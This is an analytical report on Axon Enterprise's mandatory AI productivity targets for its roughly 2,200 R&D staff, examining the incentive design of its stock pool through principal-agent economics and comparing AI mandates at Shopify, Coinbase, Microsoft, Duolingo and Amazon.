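# Axon's mandatory AI productivity targets for its research and development staff

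## What does Axon make, and who works in its R&D team?

Axon Enterprise, the American company that makes the Taser, has set mandatory productivity targets for the 2,200 people in its research and development (R&D) team, Fortune reported on 14 October 2026. Axon wants the team to use AI in its work to meet the targets, according to *Taser maker Axon is mandating AI use to speed up work* (Kell, 2026). Kell also described growing criticism of the AI tools that Axon sells to police, including software that drafts police reports and cameras that read number plates.

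### From the Taser to Axon

Rick Smith, who is still chief executive, founded Axon in an Arizona garage in 1993. He set out to redesign an electric weapon that a NASA scientist had invented so that police forces would accept it. A Taser shoots barbed probes on thin wires, and the current between the probes makes the target's muscles seize up. Kell reported that Axon has sold more than a million Tasers.

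Axon began in September 1993 as ICER Corporation. It became AIR TASER that December, TASER International in 1998, and Axon Enterprise in April 2017, according to its annual report for 2025 (Axon, 2026). By then it was already expanding its products well beyond weapons.

Axon makes body cameras, small video cameras that officers wear on their uniforms to record the sights and sounds of encounters. Axon says its cameras have recorded over 60 million hours of footage, which police must store in a way that ensures it can be used as evidence in court. Axon therefore also sells Axon Evidence, an online service where agencies keep video and other files, along with a record of who has handled them. Agencies buy cameras once every few years but pay for storage continuously.

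Axon has since added several other sources of data, partly by buying companies:

- Fusus is software that brings live video from many owners' cameras into one police control room. Axon counts more than 300,000 connected community cameras.
- Dedrone detects other people's drones and helps to stop them. It protected all 11 American stadiums at the 2026 World Cup.
- Axon 911, which Axon built from the purchases of Prepared and Carbyne, handles emergency calls.
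- Axon Outpost and Axon Lightpost are fixed licence plate readers. A licence plate reader is a camera with software that records passing number plates, with the time and place, in a searchable database.

Axon entered the fixed license plate reader market only in 2025, and some cities are already resisting the technology. It also sells its own drones, virtual reality training for officers, and a smaller body camera for shop and hospital staff. In November 2026 it expanded its drone business with a $1.2 billion deal that makes it the exclusive distributor of Skydio's drones to police in the United States and Canada (Roebuck, 2026, *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police in U.S*).

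Smith wrote to shareholders in 2026 that the company had come under pressure a decade earlier to drop its hardware and rely on software, which earns higher margins, but he refused. He now argues that everyone can get the best AI models, so the advantage lies in the cameras and weapons that officers already carry, and in the data those devices collect. This is a sales pitch as well as a strategy, but it explains why a company with a large software business still employs people to design batteries and cartridges.

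Axon still sells mainly to police and other public bodies, and American law enforcement is its largest customer group. No single customer accounted for more than 10% of sales in 2023, 2024 or 2025.

### The AI Era Plan

Police get most of Axon's new AI features through a subscription, the AI Era Plan. For one price, it includes live translation through the body camera, automatic transcription, a chatbot that answers questions about department policy, and Draft One, which turns body camera audio into a first draft of a police report. Several of these tools use a large language model, a program that can write, summarise, translate and answer questions because it has learned from vast amounts of text to predict which words come next.

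Axon reported booking about $750 million in the plan's first full year, faster than for any single software product it had sold before. A booking is an order that has yet to become income, and Axon's contracts often run for many years. In mid-2026, it expected to deliver only 20% to 25% of its $15.1 billion order book within twelve months. AI revenue grew more than 700% in the first quarter of 2026 compared with a year before, though finance chief Brittany Bagley pointed out in Axon's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that the base was small.

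The plan gives Axon a commercial reason to develop products quickly. Smith describes it as "the package and the promise", and part of its appeal is that Axon keeps adding new tools. On the same call, the company's president, Joshua Isner, praised the product team for adding features quickly. He also described a contest in which customers propose product ideas. Axon was building one of them and hoped to release it within a couple of months to everyone who had attended its April conference.

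Competition pushes in the same direction. Axon names nine rivals in AI report drafting alone, including Motorola Solutions, its long-standing competitor in police equipment. In its annual report, Axon warns investors that late or defective products could hurt revenue. Such warnings are routine in company filings, but speeding up a team to avoid late products may increase the risk of defective ones.

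### Who the 2,200 are

Jeff Kunins runs the R&D organisation. He is both chief product officer, who decides what Axon builds, and chief technology officer, who is responsible for how it is built. Many companies give those jobs to two people. Kunins joined in September 2019 from Amazon, where he was a vice president for the Kindle e-reader and then for entertainment on the Alexa voice assistant. Before that he held product jobs at Skype, Microsoft and Tellme Networks.

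His teams cover product management, software and hardware engineering, AI, design and security. Between them they make nearly everything described above, and the work varies a great deal:

- Hardware engineers design the Tasers, cameras and sensors.
- Firmware engineers write the software that sits inside a device and controls it, such as the code that starts a camera recording.
- Cloud engineers build the online services for evidence, records and live video.
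- AI staff adapt language models to police work and test what comes out.
- Product managers decide what to build next, and designers work out how an officer will use it.

These kinds of work move at different speeds. A cloud engineer can change a web service in an afternoon, while a Taser model stays on the market for 10 to 15 years, by Isner's account, and a body camera for five or more. Regulation also slows hardware development. American law classes the newest model, the Taser 10, as a firearm because of how it propels its probes, and export rules may require a licence before a foreign employee can see some of the weapon's technology. AI that writes code does little to change this, so one productivity target will probably mean different things to a firmware engineer and a web developer.

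The most important tool for the software staff is the coding agent, an AI system that follows a written instruction to write, run and correct software over many steps. For example, if an engineer asks for a new search filter in the evidence system, the agent finds the relevant files, edits them, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again until the tests pass.

The engineer submits the result as a pull request, which is a proposed change to a program's code. In code review, colleagues check the change for mistakes and security holes, then approve it or send it back. The team merges it into the shared code only after it is approved. A coding agent can greatly reduce the time spent writing code while leaving just as much to review, or more.

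The targets cover a very large part of Axon. At the end of 2025 the company had more than 5,100 full-time employees, about 1,000 (24%) more than a year earlier, with the growth mainly in sales and R&D. It also had more than 1,200 temporary workers, including contractors and interns. The 2,200 people in R&D would be about 43% of that full-time staff. The real share in October 2026 was probably somewhat lower, if Axon kept hiring and if the 2,200 include some contractors.

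The spending is large too. The table combines Google's listing of Axon's quarterly accounts with latest-quarter figures from Axon's August letter to shareholders (Axon, 2026).

| Quarter ending | Revenue | R&D expense | R&D as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | $669m | $163m | 24.3% |
| September 2025 | $711m | $177m | 24.9% |
| December 2025 | $797m | $193m | 24.2% |
| March 2026 | $807m | $189m | 23.4% |
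| June 2026 | $904m | $209m | 23.1% |

Over the last four of those quarters, Axon spent about $768 million on R&D. Spending in the June 2026 quarter was 29% higher than a year earlier, but revenue grew faster, so R&D's share of revenue fell by about a percentage point. Before the news of the targets broke, Axon was hiring, increasing its R&D spending, and trying to get more out of the people it had.

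Of the $209 million in the June quarter, $62 million was stock-based compensation, the accounting cost of paying staff in Axon shares rather than cash. The company gives shares to employees widely and also has a long-term plan that pays out only if the share price and the business hit set goals. Shares made up about 87% of Kunins's target pay for 2025. His cash bonus that year depended partly on orders for new products and on how many customers adopted them.

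Smith has already told shareholders that the work is speeding up, writing in the 2026 letter of "teams delivering multiples of their original roadmaps" (their plans for what to build and when). He gave no figures, and a team can exceed its roadmap without getting faster if the plan was modest.

### Results in 2026

Axon was growing fast when it set the targets. Revenue rose 33% in 2025 to $2.8 billion, the company's fourth straight year of growth above 30%. But net income fell to $125 million, or 4.5% of revenue, from $377 million the year before.

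Axon's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $904 million, up 35% from a year earlier. By the company's count, this was its tenth consecutive quarter of growth above 30%. Software and services brought in $398 million and devices $507 million. Axon raised its forecast for full-year growth to between 32% and 34%.

The run ended in the next quarter. *Axon Enterprise Q3 2026* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reported on 5 November that revenue for July to September was $909 million, up 28%. Analysts had expected about $937 million. Axon also cut its growth forecast for the year to about 30%, citing delays to three federal deployments of Dedrone's counter-drone equipment, worth roughly $130 million together. The delayed orders are large enough to account for the whole cut, which is about $115 million even when measured from the top of the old forecast to the bottom of the new one.

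The slowdown was in hardware. Software and services revenue grew 43%, up from 36% in the second quarter, so device revenue growth must have fallen from 35% to less than 28%. Growth in Platform Solutions, the product group that includes Dedrone's equipment, slowed from 123% to 106%. Axon still made a profit, after a loss a year earlier, according to dpa-AFX's *Axon Swings To Profit In Q3; Invests $1.2 Bln In Skydio* (2026).

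Axon's share price had already fallen by roughly a third in three months. The shares traded at about $608 on 5 August, just before the second-quarter results, according to Associated Press' *Axon* (2026). By early afternoon on 5 November, a few hours before the third-quarter results, they were at about $401. The fall also affected R&D staff, because the shares Axon had already promised them lost a third of their value.

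## What must Axon's R&D staff do, and what has not been disclosed?

Six months before Fortune's article, Kunins described a productivity rule for his teams and gave figures for it in a webinar about hiring. He is the source for every figure on what the rule requires and has achieved.

### The 10% rule

Provn, a Seattle recruitment company, hosted the April 2026 webinar on how Kunins chooses engineers. He said that every squad, Axon's word for a small product team, had "a minimum 10% compression target". Squads that beat the target get half of the savings back through a pool of company shares. Kunins put the results so far at "around 25% across 2,000 people", according to Provn's *Jeff Kunins on product sense and building for a user* (2026).

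Provn's write-up doesn't define "compression". Kunins spoke of savings, so he probably meant delivering the same work with less time or money. If so, a squad that meets the 10% minimum does ten weeks' work in nine, which is about 11% more work per week. A 25% saving means a third more work per week. Across 2,000 people, it would free up the time of 500.

Kunins also compared coding agents to an army of PhDs who have never worked in industry and are equally confident whether right or wrong. Engineers therefore have to turn a vague wish into a precise specification, divide up the work, hand it to the agents and check the results, he said. Checking is harder at Axon than at most software companies because almost nobody there has ever needed to log evidence for a court case or answer an emergency call. When Kunins worked on Skype, his team used it all day and noticed what was wrong with it.

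Kunins said the staff include a small group of "Jedis" who are already 100 times as productive, a larger group who are "ostriching" in the hope that AI is a fad, and a big middle group who are working hard to change. Axon pairs the Jedis with people on other teams to spread their habits.

The 100-fold figure cannot be on the same scale as the 25%. If seven people out of 2,000 did 100 times their former work, they would account for the whole 25% saving, and the other 1,993 would have gained nothing. Kunins was presumably speaking loosely, or thinking of a few tasks that agents do very quickly.

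### The camera appliance

As proof, Kunins cited a team that rewrote the firmware and software for a camera appliance, dedicated hardware for business customers, in a couple of months. The team had no experience with internet-connected devices or with managing them remotely. Kunins estimated that a team of top specialists would have needed close to a year.

If he is right, the team cut the calendar time by roughly 80%, far more than the target requires. But the year is his estimate of how long the rewrite would otherwise have taken, and such estimates can easily be too high or too low. Provn did not report how many people worked on the rewrite, whether customers are using the result, or how many faults turned up afterwards. A rewrite may also suit coding agents unusually well, because they can use the old version as a guide to what the new one has to do, which a squad inventing a product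 cannot.

Kunins also told Provn that deep knowledge of a technical field now matters less when he hires, but that firmware remains an exception. This fits awkwardly with his best example of what AI can do, a firmware rewrite by people who were new to that kind of device. Perhaps some of them knew firmware from other products. If not, either the exception is weaker than he thinks or the rewrite carries risks that specialists would have spotted.

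### What Axon told investors

In the same month, Smith wrote in Axon's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) that nobody should be "more aggressive or more thoughtful on AI than Axon". He praised the teams' speed in his letter to shareholders but did not mention a target or a percentage.

Isner came closer to the subject in August, on the second-quarter earnings call. He said that Axon had begun removing layers of management a little over a year earlier and had invested in AI tools for its staff at the same time. According to the transcript published by VectorShift, he said Axon had not asked people to "use AI for the sake of using AI" but had deliberately introduced the tools where they could make people more effective. Axon now holds regular hackathons and recognizes teams that find ways to move faster. Isner did not mention compression, the stock pool or any minimum in his prepared remarks.

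Kunins's account makes the 25% figure harder to interpret because Axon removed management layers and brought in AI over the same period. Having fewer approvals to wait for could speed up a squad even without AI. To separate the two effects, Axon would have to compare squads that had only one of the changes, and he mentioned no such comparison.

Axon's accounts don't show a saving of that size either. A quarter of its yearly R&D spending would be about $190 million, yet that spending was still rising almost as fast as revenue in the June quarter. Bagley, the chief operating and financial officer, kept the full-year forecast for adjusted profit margin at about 25.5%. She explained the forecast by citing tariff refunds and rising memory chip prices, and did not mention R&D savings. Kunins's figure could still be right, because Axon could be using the gain to develop more products or to avoid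 hiring, but investors cannot check the 25% against R&D spending.

The third-quarter results, reported in November, are also little help in judging the AI targets. Axon's adjusted earnings were $1.72 a share, below the roughly $1.89 analysts had expected. 24/7 Wall St. attributed the shortfall mainly to delays in counter-drone deployments, which faster coding would probably not have prevented.

### Is Axon requiring AI use or results?

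Fortune said in its October headline that Axon "is mandating AI use to speed up work", but in the summary line Kell described mandatory productivity targets for the R&D team. A company can have either rule without the other.

The 10% rule that Kunins described in April is an output target, which requires staff to deliver more, or deliver the same with less, whatever tools they use. A squad could meet it even without AI, by cancelling unnecessary meetings, and could miss it despite running coding agents all day if the work finished no sooner than before. A usage mandate would instead require staff to use AI tools. Managers could enforce it by counting logins or tokens, the small pieces of text AI companies use to measure how much work their models do.

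In practice, Axon clearly expects its squads to meet their targets with AI. Kunins would hardly talk of "ostriching" if he thought staff were free to ignore the tools, and Axon now has job candidates code with AI agents during the interview. So the headline fairly describes the pressure on staff, but it is a poor guide to what Axon measures. Axon may also have added a formal usage rule after August, when Isner said that it was not pushing AI for its own sake.

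Some executives would prefer the output target. Scott Wu, who runs Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, said that technology companies had got "carried away" with leaderboards that rank staff by the tokens they use, and that they should measure output instead (Rogelberg, 2026, *Cognition CEO says tech companies got ‘carried away’ with token leaderboards*). His advice is more believable because his business gains when programmers use more AI. Dropbox has chosen not to impose a mandate. Its technology chief, Ali Dasdan, makes the tools widely available and leaves employees to experiment (Kell, 2026, *Dropbox's CTO wants every employee at the cloud-storage company to use AI*).

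Axon measures AI use, at least across the company as a whole. Its job advert *Senior Software Engineer, AI Platform* describes an internal platform called Cortex, which gives employees chat assistants and language models comparable to OpenAI's GPT series. Cortex lets those models read from and write to the systems where staff keep their documents, messages, task lists and business data. The new engineer's duties include building monitoring that can trace who uses the platform and how.

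Axon also sought someone to promote the tools to its staff. The duties in its *AI Evangelist* job listing include training employees on Cortex, Claude and Copilot, and running a network of enthusiasts who spread AI use within their teams. The evangelist would also report on usage, engagement, satisfaction and business impact, and maintain a safety guide to "vibe coding", which means letting AI write software from a loose description, often without reading the code closely.

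Those numbers would be enough to run a usage mandate, but neither advert links them to anyone's target, pay or performance review. The Cortex team is part of Axon's data organisation and serves finance, sales and legal staff as well as engineers. Most companies that roll out new software track whether people use it.

### Are the October targets the same as the April ones?

The two targets may well be the same, since both are about productivity, both apply across Kunins's organisation, and the two headcounts are close. The rise from 2,000 people to 2,200 could reflect hiring, or Kunins could have been rounding in April.

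Kunins gave Provn's audience no date for ending or changing the 10% minimum, and Fortune's summary line gives no percentage. Axon also had a reason to raise the minimum between April and October. If squads were already averaging 25% in April, a 10% target had become easy for most of them to meet. The safest reading is that Axon had a 10% minimum for each squad in April and mandatory targets of some kind in October.

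### What is missing from the figures

Provn's recording of the webinar runs 58 minutes, and its written account quotes three sentences from Kunins on the targets. Those sentences leave out most of what an outsider would need to judge the 25%.

Kunins did not say what baseline a squad's 10% saving is measured against. It could be the squad's pace last year, the time a similar project took, or the squad's own estimate of how long the work would take without AI. The squad's own estimate is the easiest to inflate, and Kunins judged the camera appliance in much the same way, against a guess about specialists.

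It also matters, especially to long-serving staff, whether Axon fixed the baseline once or resets it every year. If the baseline is fixed, a squad that has reached 25% needs no further gains. If it resets, the squad must find another 10% each year, and after three years it would be doing the original work in 27% less time.

Kunins did not name a unit of measurement either. Take an invented squad of eight people who plan to build a feature in 12 weeks. They borrow two engineers from another squad, use $35,000 worth of AI tools and finish in nine weeks. Suppose that each person costs $7,000 a week, roughly what Axon's R&D spending comes to per head. The squad's score then depends on what Axon counts:

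| What Axon counts | Plan | Result | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 12 weeks | 9 weeks | 25% |
| Staff time | 96 person-weeks | 90 person-weeks | 6% |
| Cost, including AI tools | $672,000 | $665,000 | 1% |

The squad passes easily on the first measure and fails on the other two. Kunins's promise to return half the savings suggests that Axon converts the result into money at some point, but the appliance example was about calendar time. Even a careful count of hours might not capture the value to Axon, because an hour saved is worth something to the company only if the engineer spends it on useful work. Herrera (2026) reported in *The real hurdle to enterprise AI isn't fixing productivity KPIs* that speakers at a Fortune conference in June argued that hours saved are the wrong measure of what AI does for a company.

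Someone also has to decide whether a saving is real. Squads that report their own savings would be assessing work that earns them shares, while managers would be assessing their own departments. Kunins runs the organisation whose results he announced. Axon's finance staff may check the claims, but Kunins did not mention this in the remarks that Provn published. PricewaterhouseCoopers audits Axon's financial statements, but these do not include a productivity figure that an executive quotes in a webinar. Provn matches companies with engineers, so it had little reason to press a guest who was explaining why Axon is a good place to work.

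Kunins described the reward for squads that meet the target, but not what happens to a squad that misses it. Words such as "minimum" and "mandatory" imply some consequence. Axon might only withhold the shares, or it might also send in a Jedi to help, give the squad's manager a lower rating, or assign the squad fewer people next year. Staff would reasonably want to know which, particularly those who build hardware, because a coding agent can do less of their work.

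The 25% average does not show how many squads missed the minimum. If half the squads saved 45% and the other half saved 5%, the average would be 25%, but half would be below the minimum. A wide spread is likely, given Kunins's description of Jedis and ostriches. Provn did not report how many squads fell short or what Axon did about them.

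## What incentives do the targets and the stock pool create?

Under Axon's scheme, a squad that saves more than 10% gets a share of the gain. This works like a contract between the company and the squad. Economists have studied such contracts since about 1970 as the principal-agent problem. An employer (the principal) cannot see everything an employee (the agent) does, so it pays for a result it can measure, and the employee works towards that measure. Whether Axon benefits depends heavily on details that Kunins has not given.

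### What a saving is worth

If compression means less labour for the same work, a saving of *c* raises output per hour by *c*/(1 − *c*). A squad would need a 50% saving, twice the average Kunins reported, to double its output per hour.

Suppose a hypothetical squad of eight people costs Axon $300,000 per person a year, or $2.4 million in total. If the squad does a year's work with 25% less labour, it saves $600,000. According to Provn, Kunins said that Axon would "give back half the savings they drive" to teams that beat the target. If he meant half of all the savings, the squad shares $300,000 and each member gets $37,500 in stock. If he meant half of the savings beyond the 10% minimum, only $360,000 counts and each member gets $22,500. His words fit the first reading slightly better, but Axon might well decline to pay for the first 10% because it calls that a minimum.

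| Saving | Rise in output per hour | Stock per member if all savings count | Stock per member if only savings beyond 10% count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | $0 | $0 |
| 11% | 12% | $16,500 | $1,500 |
| 25% | 33% | $37,500 | $22,500 |
| 50% | 100% | $75,000 | $60,000 |

The two readings differ most in the incentives they give a squad near the minimum. If all savings count, a squad that moves from 10% to 11% saves Axon another $24,000 and collects $132,000 in stock. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2016), describes a salesperson whose monthly bonus has a similar jump. If she is far short of the target near the end of the month, or has already passed it, she may delay sales until the next month to get a head start. A squad stuck at 6% could likewise leave a nearly finished job open until the next period. If only savings beyond 10% count, the payout doesn't jump,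 but a squad below the minimum still earns nothing for a small improvement and so has some reason to wait.

The payouts could be large for Axon too. At the invented $300,000 a head, a 25% saving across 2,000 people is $150 million a year, and the pool's half would be $75 million. On Axon's earnings call in May, a week after Provn published its account, Bagley forecast $590 million to $620 million of stock-based pay for the whole company in 2026, so the pool would be about an eighth of the total. She expected that total to stay roughly flat over the next few years, and neither she nor Kunins mentioned the pool. The real payouts may be much smaller than in the example, or Axon may fund the pool with shares it would have given staff anyway, which would mainly move pay from slower squads to faster ones.

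Paying in shares also means staff receive less if the share price falls. The fall between August and November would have cut a $37,500 award to about $24,700. Axon could avoid this by fixing awards in dollars until it hands over the shares.

### The case for the design

Axon's rule rewards results, so a squad gains nothing by running coding agents for show. Squads can also choose their own methods, which makes sense because Axon builds both Taser firmware and web services, and no single instruction from head office would suit both.

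The stock pool gives staff a share of the productivity gains, and so a reason to reveal them. Without it, a squad that proved it could do its work with six people instead of eight would mainly have shown Axon that two of its members weren't needed.

Some theory supports an equal split. Holmström cited a 1978 paper by Hurwicz and Shapiro on sharecropping, where a farmer and a landowner commonly take half the crop each. They showed that an equal split can make sense for a landowner who knows little about the farmer's circumstances and wants the best guaranteed result.

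Paying out less than the full saving also limits the reward for manipulation. In one of Holmström's examples, measured output *x* is the sum of real work *e*₁ and manipulation *e*₂, but the company values only *e*₁. Workers do more of both when they keep a larger share of *x*. Lowering the share slightly from 100% loses the company almost no useful work and reduces the effort wasted on manipulation, so the best share is below 100%. This supports some discount, but not 50% in particular.

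### Who sets the baseline?

Goodhart's law is the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Compression is especially vulnerable to this because it compares what a squad spent on a job, which Axon can count, with what the squad would have spent without AI, which Axon can only guess.

A squad that expects a job to take 90 person-weeks can write 100 in the plan. If the job then takes 90, the squad has saved 10% on paper without changing anything. To show a 25% saving this way, it would have to inflate its estimate by a third. Padding earns as much stock as real savings of the same dollar value and takes far less work.

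Central planners had the same trouble with factories. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) starts from the fact that a firm generally knows more than the planner about what it can produce. Holmström faced this problem in his first job, at the Finnish conglomerate Ahlstrom. When he was 23, the company sent him to its factories to collect data for a model that would guide investment. The managers wanted to know which numbers would get their factory enough money. He came to doubt the data and suggested dropping the project.

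Padding an estimate of how long a job would take without AI doesn't require much dishonesty, because these estimates will get vaguer as fewer engineers work that way. Under enough pressure, though, people do cheat. Holmström's example is the American bank Wells Fargo, which measured its branch managers daily against sales goals. Some managers opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The bank made about $2.6 million from the sham accounts and paid $185 million in penalties.

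Axon could have someone outside the squad set the baseline before work starts, using records of similar jobs. This would suit routine work better than new products, which have no close precedent. Axon could also compare squads with one another, which would remove the effect of improvements that help them all equally. If an AI company releases a better coding agent in June, for example, every squad may speed up in July without trying harder, and under a fixed baseline Axon would reward them all for the AI company's progress. But Holmström warned that people who work together may cooperate less, or collude, when their employer compares them. An outsider would need to know who approves each baseline, and whether they do so before the work begins, to judge how far to trust the 25% figure.

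### What happens after a squad beats its target?

A squad that does well may also make its future targets harder to meet. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) analysed the common practice of using current results to set future targets, where a manager has to weigh a larger reward now against a tougher target later. Economists use the term "ratchet effect" for the resulting temptation to hold back.

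Suppose the hypothetical squad finds a way to save 25% and has no further ideas, and Axon resets the baseline every year. If the squad reveals the whole saving at once, it collects its stock but misses the minimum the following year. It could instead save about 13.4% in each of two years, which compounds to the same 25%.

If all savings count, each member receives $37,500 over the two years either way, and the slower route lets the squad meet its target twice. Axon loses nearly $280,000 in the first year because the squad holds back. If only savings beyond 10% count, the slower route pays each member about $9,500 instead of $22,500. The squad would then choose it only if the undisclosed consequences of missing a target were quite serious.

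The evidence on whether people hold back is mixed. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found substantial ratchet effects in experiments without labour-market competition, but competition nearly eliminated them, whether market conditions favoured firms or workers. Engineers who are good with coding agents can probably find other jobs, which should make them less likely to hold back at Axon. But a squad's saving is a team result, so no member can easily prove to another employer how much of it was theirs.

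*The Ratchet Effect* used nine annual surveys of senior managers and executives, from 2011 to 2019. It found strong evidence that companies raised targets after good results. Yet managers who had done well tended to find their next target easier to meet, the opposite of what the ratchet effect predicts. One explanation is that the companies raised targets by less than the managers had improved. The pattern was stronger where long-term commitments were more credible.

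This is fairly good news for schemes like Axon's, although an engineering squad may have less power than an executive to hold the company to a promise. Guaranteeing each baseline for, say, two years would remove much of the reason for squads to hold back, but Axon would find the guarantee hard to keep once most squads easily met their targets. So how long Axon fixes a baseline matters more here than the percentage.

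### What does the target leave out?

Axon needs speed from its engineers, but it also needs evidence records that hold up in court and code that someone can safely change in five years. Producing these takes hours that a squad could otherwise report as savings.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides limited attention among several tasks. If the employer pays more for one task, the worker moves attention away from the others. In the paper's most extreme case, two tasks compete for the same hours, and the employer can measure only the first. If the second task is essential, the best contract is a flat salary with no bonus, even if the employer can measure the first task perfectly.

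Holmström and Milgrom used this to explain why homeowners seldom offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common and very disruptive, while commercial clients often do. They argued that commercial clients can safely reward speed because they can specify and check the quality of the work. Axon's target is much like a bonus for finishing early, and it is safe to the extent that Axon can check the quality of the work it gets.

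When the company cannot measure quality at all, the ideal reward for speed depends on this expression:

*B*₁ − *B*₂ × (*C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂)

*B*₁ is the value to the company of a little more effort on speed, and *B*₂ the value of a little more effort on quality. *C*₁₂ measures how much harder quality work becomes when the engineer puts more effort into speed. *C*₂₂ measures how quickly quality work gets harder as the engineer does more of it. If speed and quality compete, *C*₁₂ is positive and the company should offer a smaller reward for speed, possibly none. If effort on one makes the other easier, *C*₁₂ is negative and a larger reward makes sense.

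Coding agents could raise or lower *C*₁₂. Quality work may become easier for an engineer who has an agent write tests along with the code, but it will become harder for one who has to review three times as much unfamiliar code. The net effect probably differs between squads, which is a reason to doubt that one reward formula suits them all.

Holmström also pointed to the 2010 BP oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. He thought one likely cause was that BP had encouraged its exploration arm to be more aggressive. When people are under pressure for measurable results, making a repair slightly late or skipping a check on a backup system can seem to carry little risk. Software teams face similar choices about tests for rare failures, and skipping one usually has no consequences.

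Axon could protect quality by paying a smaller share of the savings, or by subtracting the cost of later repairs before paying anything. It could also separate the work. Holmström and Milgrom advised putting easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, with strong incentives only in the first. Security testers could then earn a plain salary with no compression target, but Kunins said that every squad has a compression target. Compulsory code review also helps because engineers cannot skip it, though a busy colleague can still do it carelessly.

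Delaying the reward may be the simplest remedy. Holmström noted that pay should depend on useful information about performance even when it arrives late. Faults in a camera or an evidence system may not appear until months after release, so Axon could hold back the shares for those months and cancel some if the product fails. Kunins did not say when staff receive the shares or whether defects reduce the award.

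### How does a squad divide the reward?

Kunins mentioned "a stock pool" without saying how Axon divides it. An even split would give each person only a weak reason to work harder. In a squad of eight, an engineer who saves Axon $1,000 would receive $62.50 in stock, because Axon keeps half and the squad shares the other $500. If Axon runs one pool for all 2,000 people, the same engineer would get 25 cents.

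This is the free-rider problem, in which a member who works harder does all the extra work but shares the benefit with the team. Holmström argued in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that an outside owner can solve it, because the owner doesn't have to pay out everything the team earns. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* describes a simple version. The owner pays each member a set wage if the team achieves the best possible result and nothing if it falls short, so anyone who slacks loses the whole wage.

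Such a contract is harsh on people who dislike risk, as most employees do. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, showed that it does not generally produce the ideal effort from them. He also analysed a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member of the team when the result is poor, but an employer seems unlikely to adopt it.

Axon's scheme has a mild form of the all-or-nothing reward if all savings count once a squad passes 10%. When a squad is near 10%, one person's extra effort could earn every member about $15,000. This jump in the reward discourages free-riding, although it also tempts squads to shift savings between periods. It has little effect on free-riding in a squad already at 25%, where one person's effort is unlikely to decide whether the squad qualifies.

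Free-riding also reduces honest effort more than it reduces padding. An engineer who works harder bears the burden alone, while a single padded estimate benefits all eight members without extra work from any of them. A large team reward could therefore do little to speed up the work while leaving the temptation to inflate the baseline almost intact.

Small squads help limit free riding, since eight people usually know who is doing their part. Axon could also divide the shares according to each person's contribution, but its most skilled AI users would then have a reason to keep their methods to themselves. Similarly, when one of Kunins's "Jedis" spends a month helping another squad, the home squad loses its fastest member and may save less that quarter. Unless Axon credits both squads, the stock pool discourages the sharing that Kunins wants.

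## How have other companies required AI use, and what followed?

Unlike Axon, the companies that have described their AI rules in the most detail do not offer staff a share of measured savings. Most began by requiring people to use AI tools, while a few asked for more output. Amazon and Meta have since scrapped rankings of AI use that staff had found ways to climb with little effort.

### Shopify makes AI a basic expectation

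Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told all staff in April 2025 that "reflexive AI usage" was now a "baseline expectation". He had encouraged them to experiment the summer before, but decided this had been "too much of a suggestion". He argued that people learn to use AI well only by using it a lot, and that many give up when their first prompt produces a poor answer.

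Shopify required teams to use AI heavily when building prototypes, and to show why AI could not do the work before asking for more people or resources. It also added questions about AI use to its performance and peer reviews. Chief executive Tobi Lütke set no quota and offered no bonus, but he told employees he couldn't see opting out working.

Shopify buys access to language models centrally and records usage by team and project, according to Bessemer Venture Partners' *Shopify’s strategy for AI-first engineering* (2026). It had been using GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, since 2021. First Round's *From Memo to Movement* describes the company's response to the memo as years in the making, so some of the AI use that followed would probably have happened without it.

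By September 2026, Lütke was unhappy with some of the results. Staff were sending one another AI-written emails and code that they hadn't properly read, leaving colleagues to work out what was wrong. He called these "slop grenades" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Shopify CEO says employees' 'slop grenades' are making more work for everyone*). He objected to the lack of checking rather than to AI use itself.

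Osmonbekov also described a 2026 survey of 962 American desk workers by BetterUp Labs and Stanford's Social Media Lab. More than half said they had sent colleagues AI output that looked polished but needed reworking, and this was more common where employers encouraged AI use. The 38% who had received such work estimated that fixing it took them 3.4 hours a month. Employers that encourage AI use will get more AI output of every quality, so the survey doesn't show that encouragement makes people careless. But Axon's target could miss the time lost to rework. If one squad saves an hour and a colleague in another squad loses an hour fixing its output, the first squad still looks faster.

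### Dismissals and performance reviews

Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange, fired some engineers who hadn't signed up for AI coding assistants. Its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, described the firings in August 2025 on a podcast hosted by John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe. Armstrong had bought licences for two assistants, and colleagues told him it would take months for even half the engineers to adopt them. He gave everyone until the end of the week to sign up and called a Saturday meeting for those who hadn't. He fired those who didn't have a good reason, such as travel, for missing the deadline.

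Armstrong admitted that this was heavy-handed and that some staff disliked it. The requirement was small, because engineers only had to get started with the tools and did not yet have to use them daily. In September 2025 he said AI was writing about 40% of Coinbase's daily code and that he wanted more than half by October. That figure doesn't show whether customers got better software or got it sooner.

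Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft had begun asking some managers to evaluate employees on their use of internal AI tools. In May 2026, Microsoft cancelled one division's licences for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because of the cost and moved engineers to its own Copilot tool, according to the Miami Herald's *Amazon joins Microsoft in sending AI message to employees*.

Duolingo, the language-learning company, also planned to evaluate staff on AI use and to let teams hire only if they couldn't automate the work. Its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, said in May 2026 that he had got carried away by impressive demonstrations. He said a company that has AI write 1,000 stories for learners may find that 20% are "pure slop". That is a reason to check AI's work before customers see it, but it is weak evidence on whether performance reviews should consider AI use.

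### Amazon's count of AI use

Amazon's retail division tracks AI use across more than 2,100 engineering teams, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is tracking AI adoption among 2,100+ retail engineering teams* (2026), which summarised an internal document obtained by Business Insider. Amazon wanted 80% of those teams to adopt "AI-native" practices, and about 60% had done so by February 2026. It expected at least 25 teams to increase their output tenfold during the year. Its measures included active users and weekly deployments of new code per engineer.

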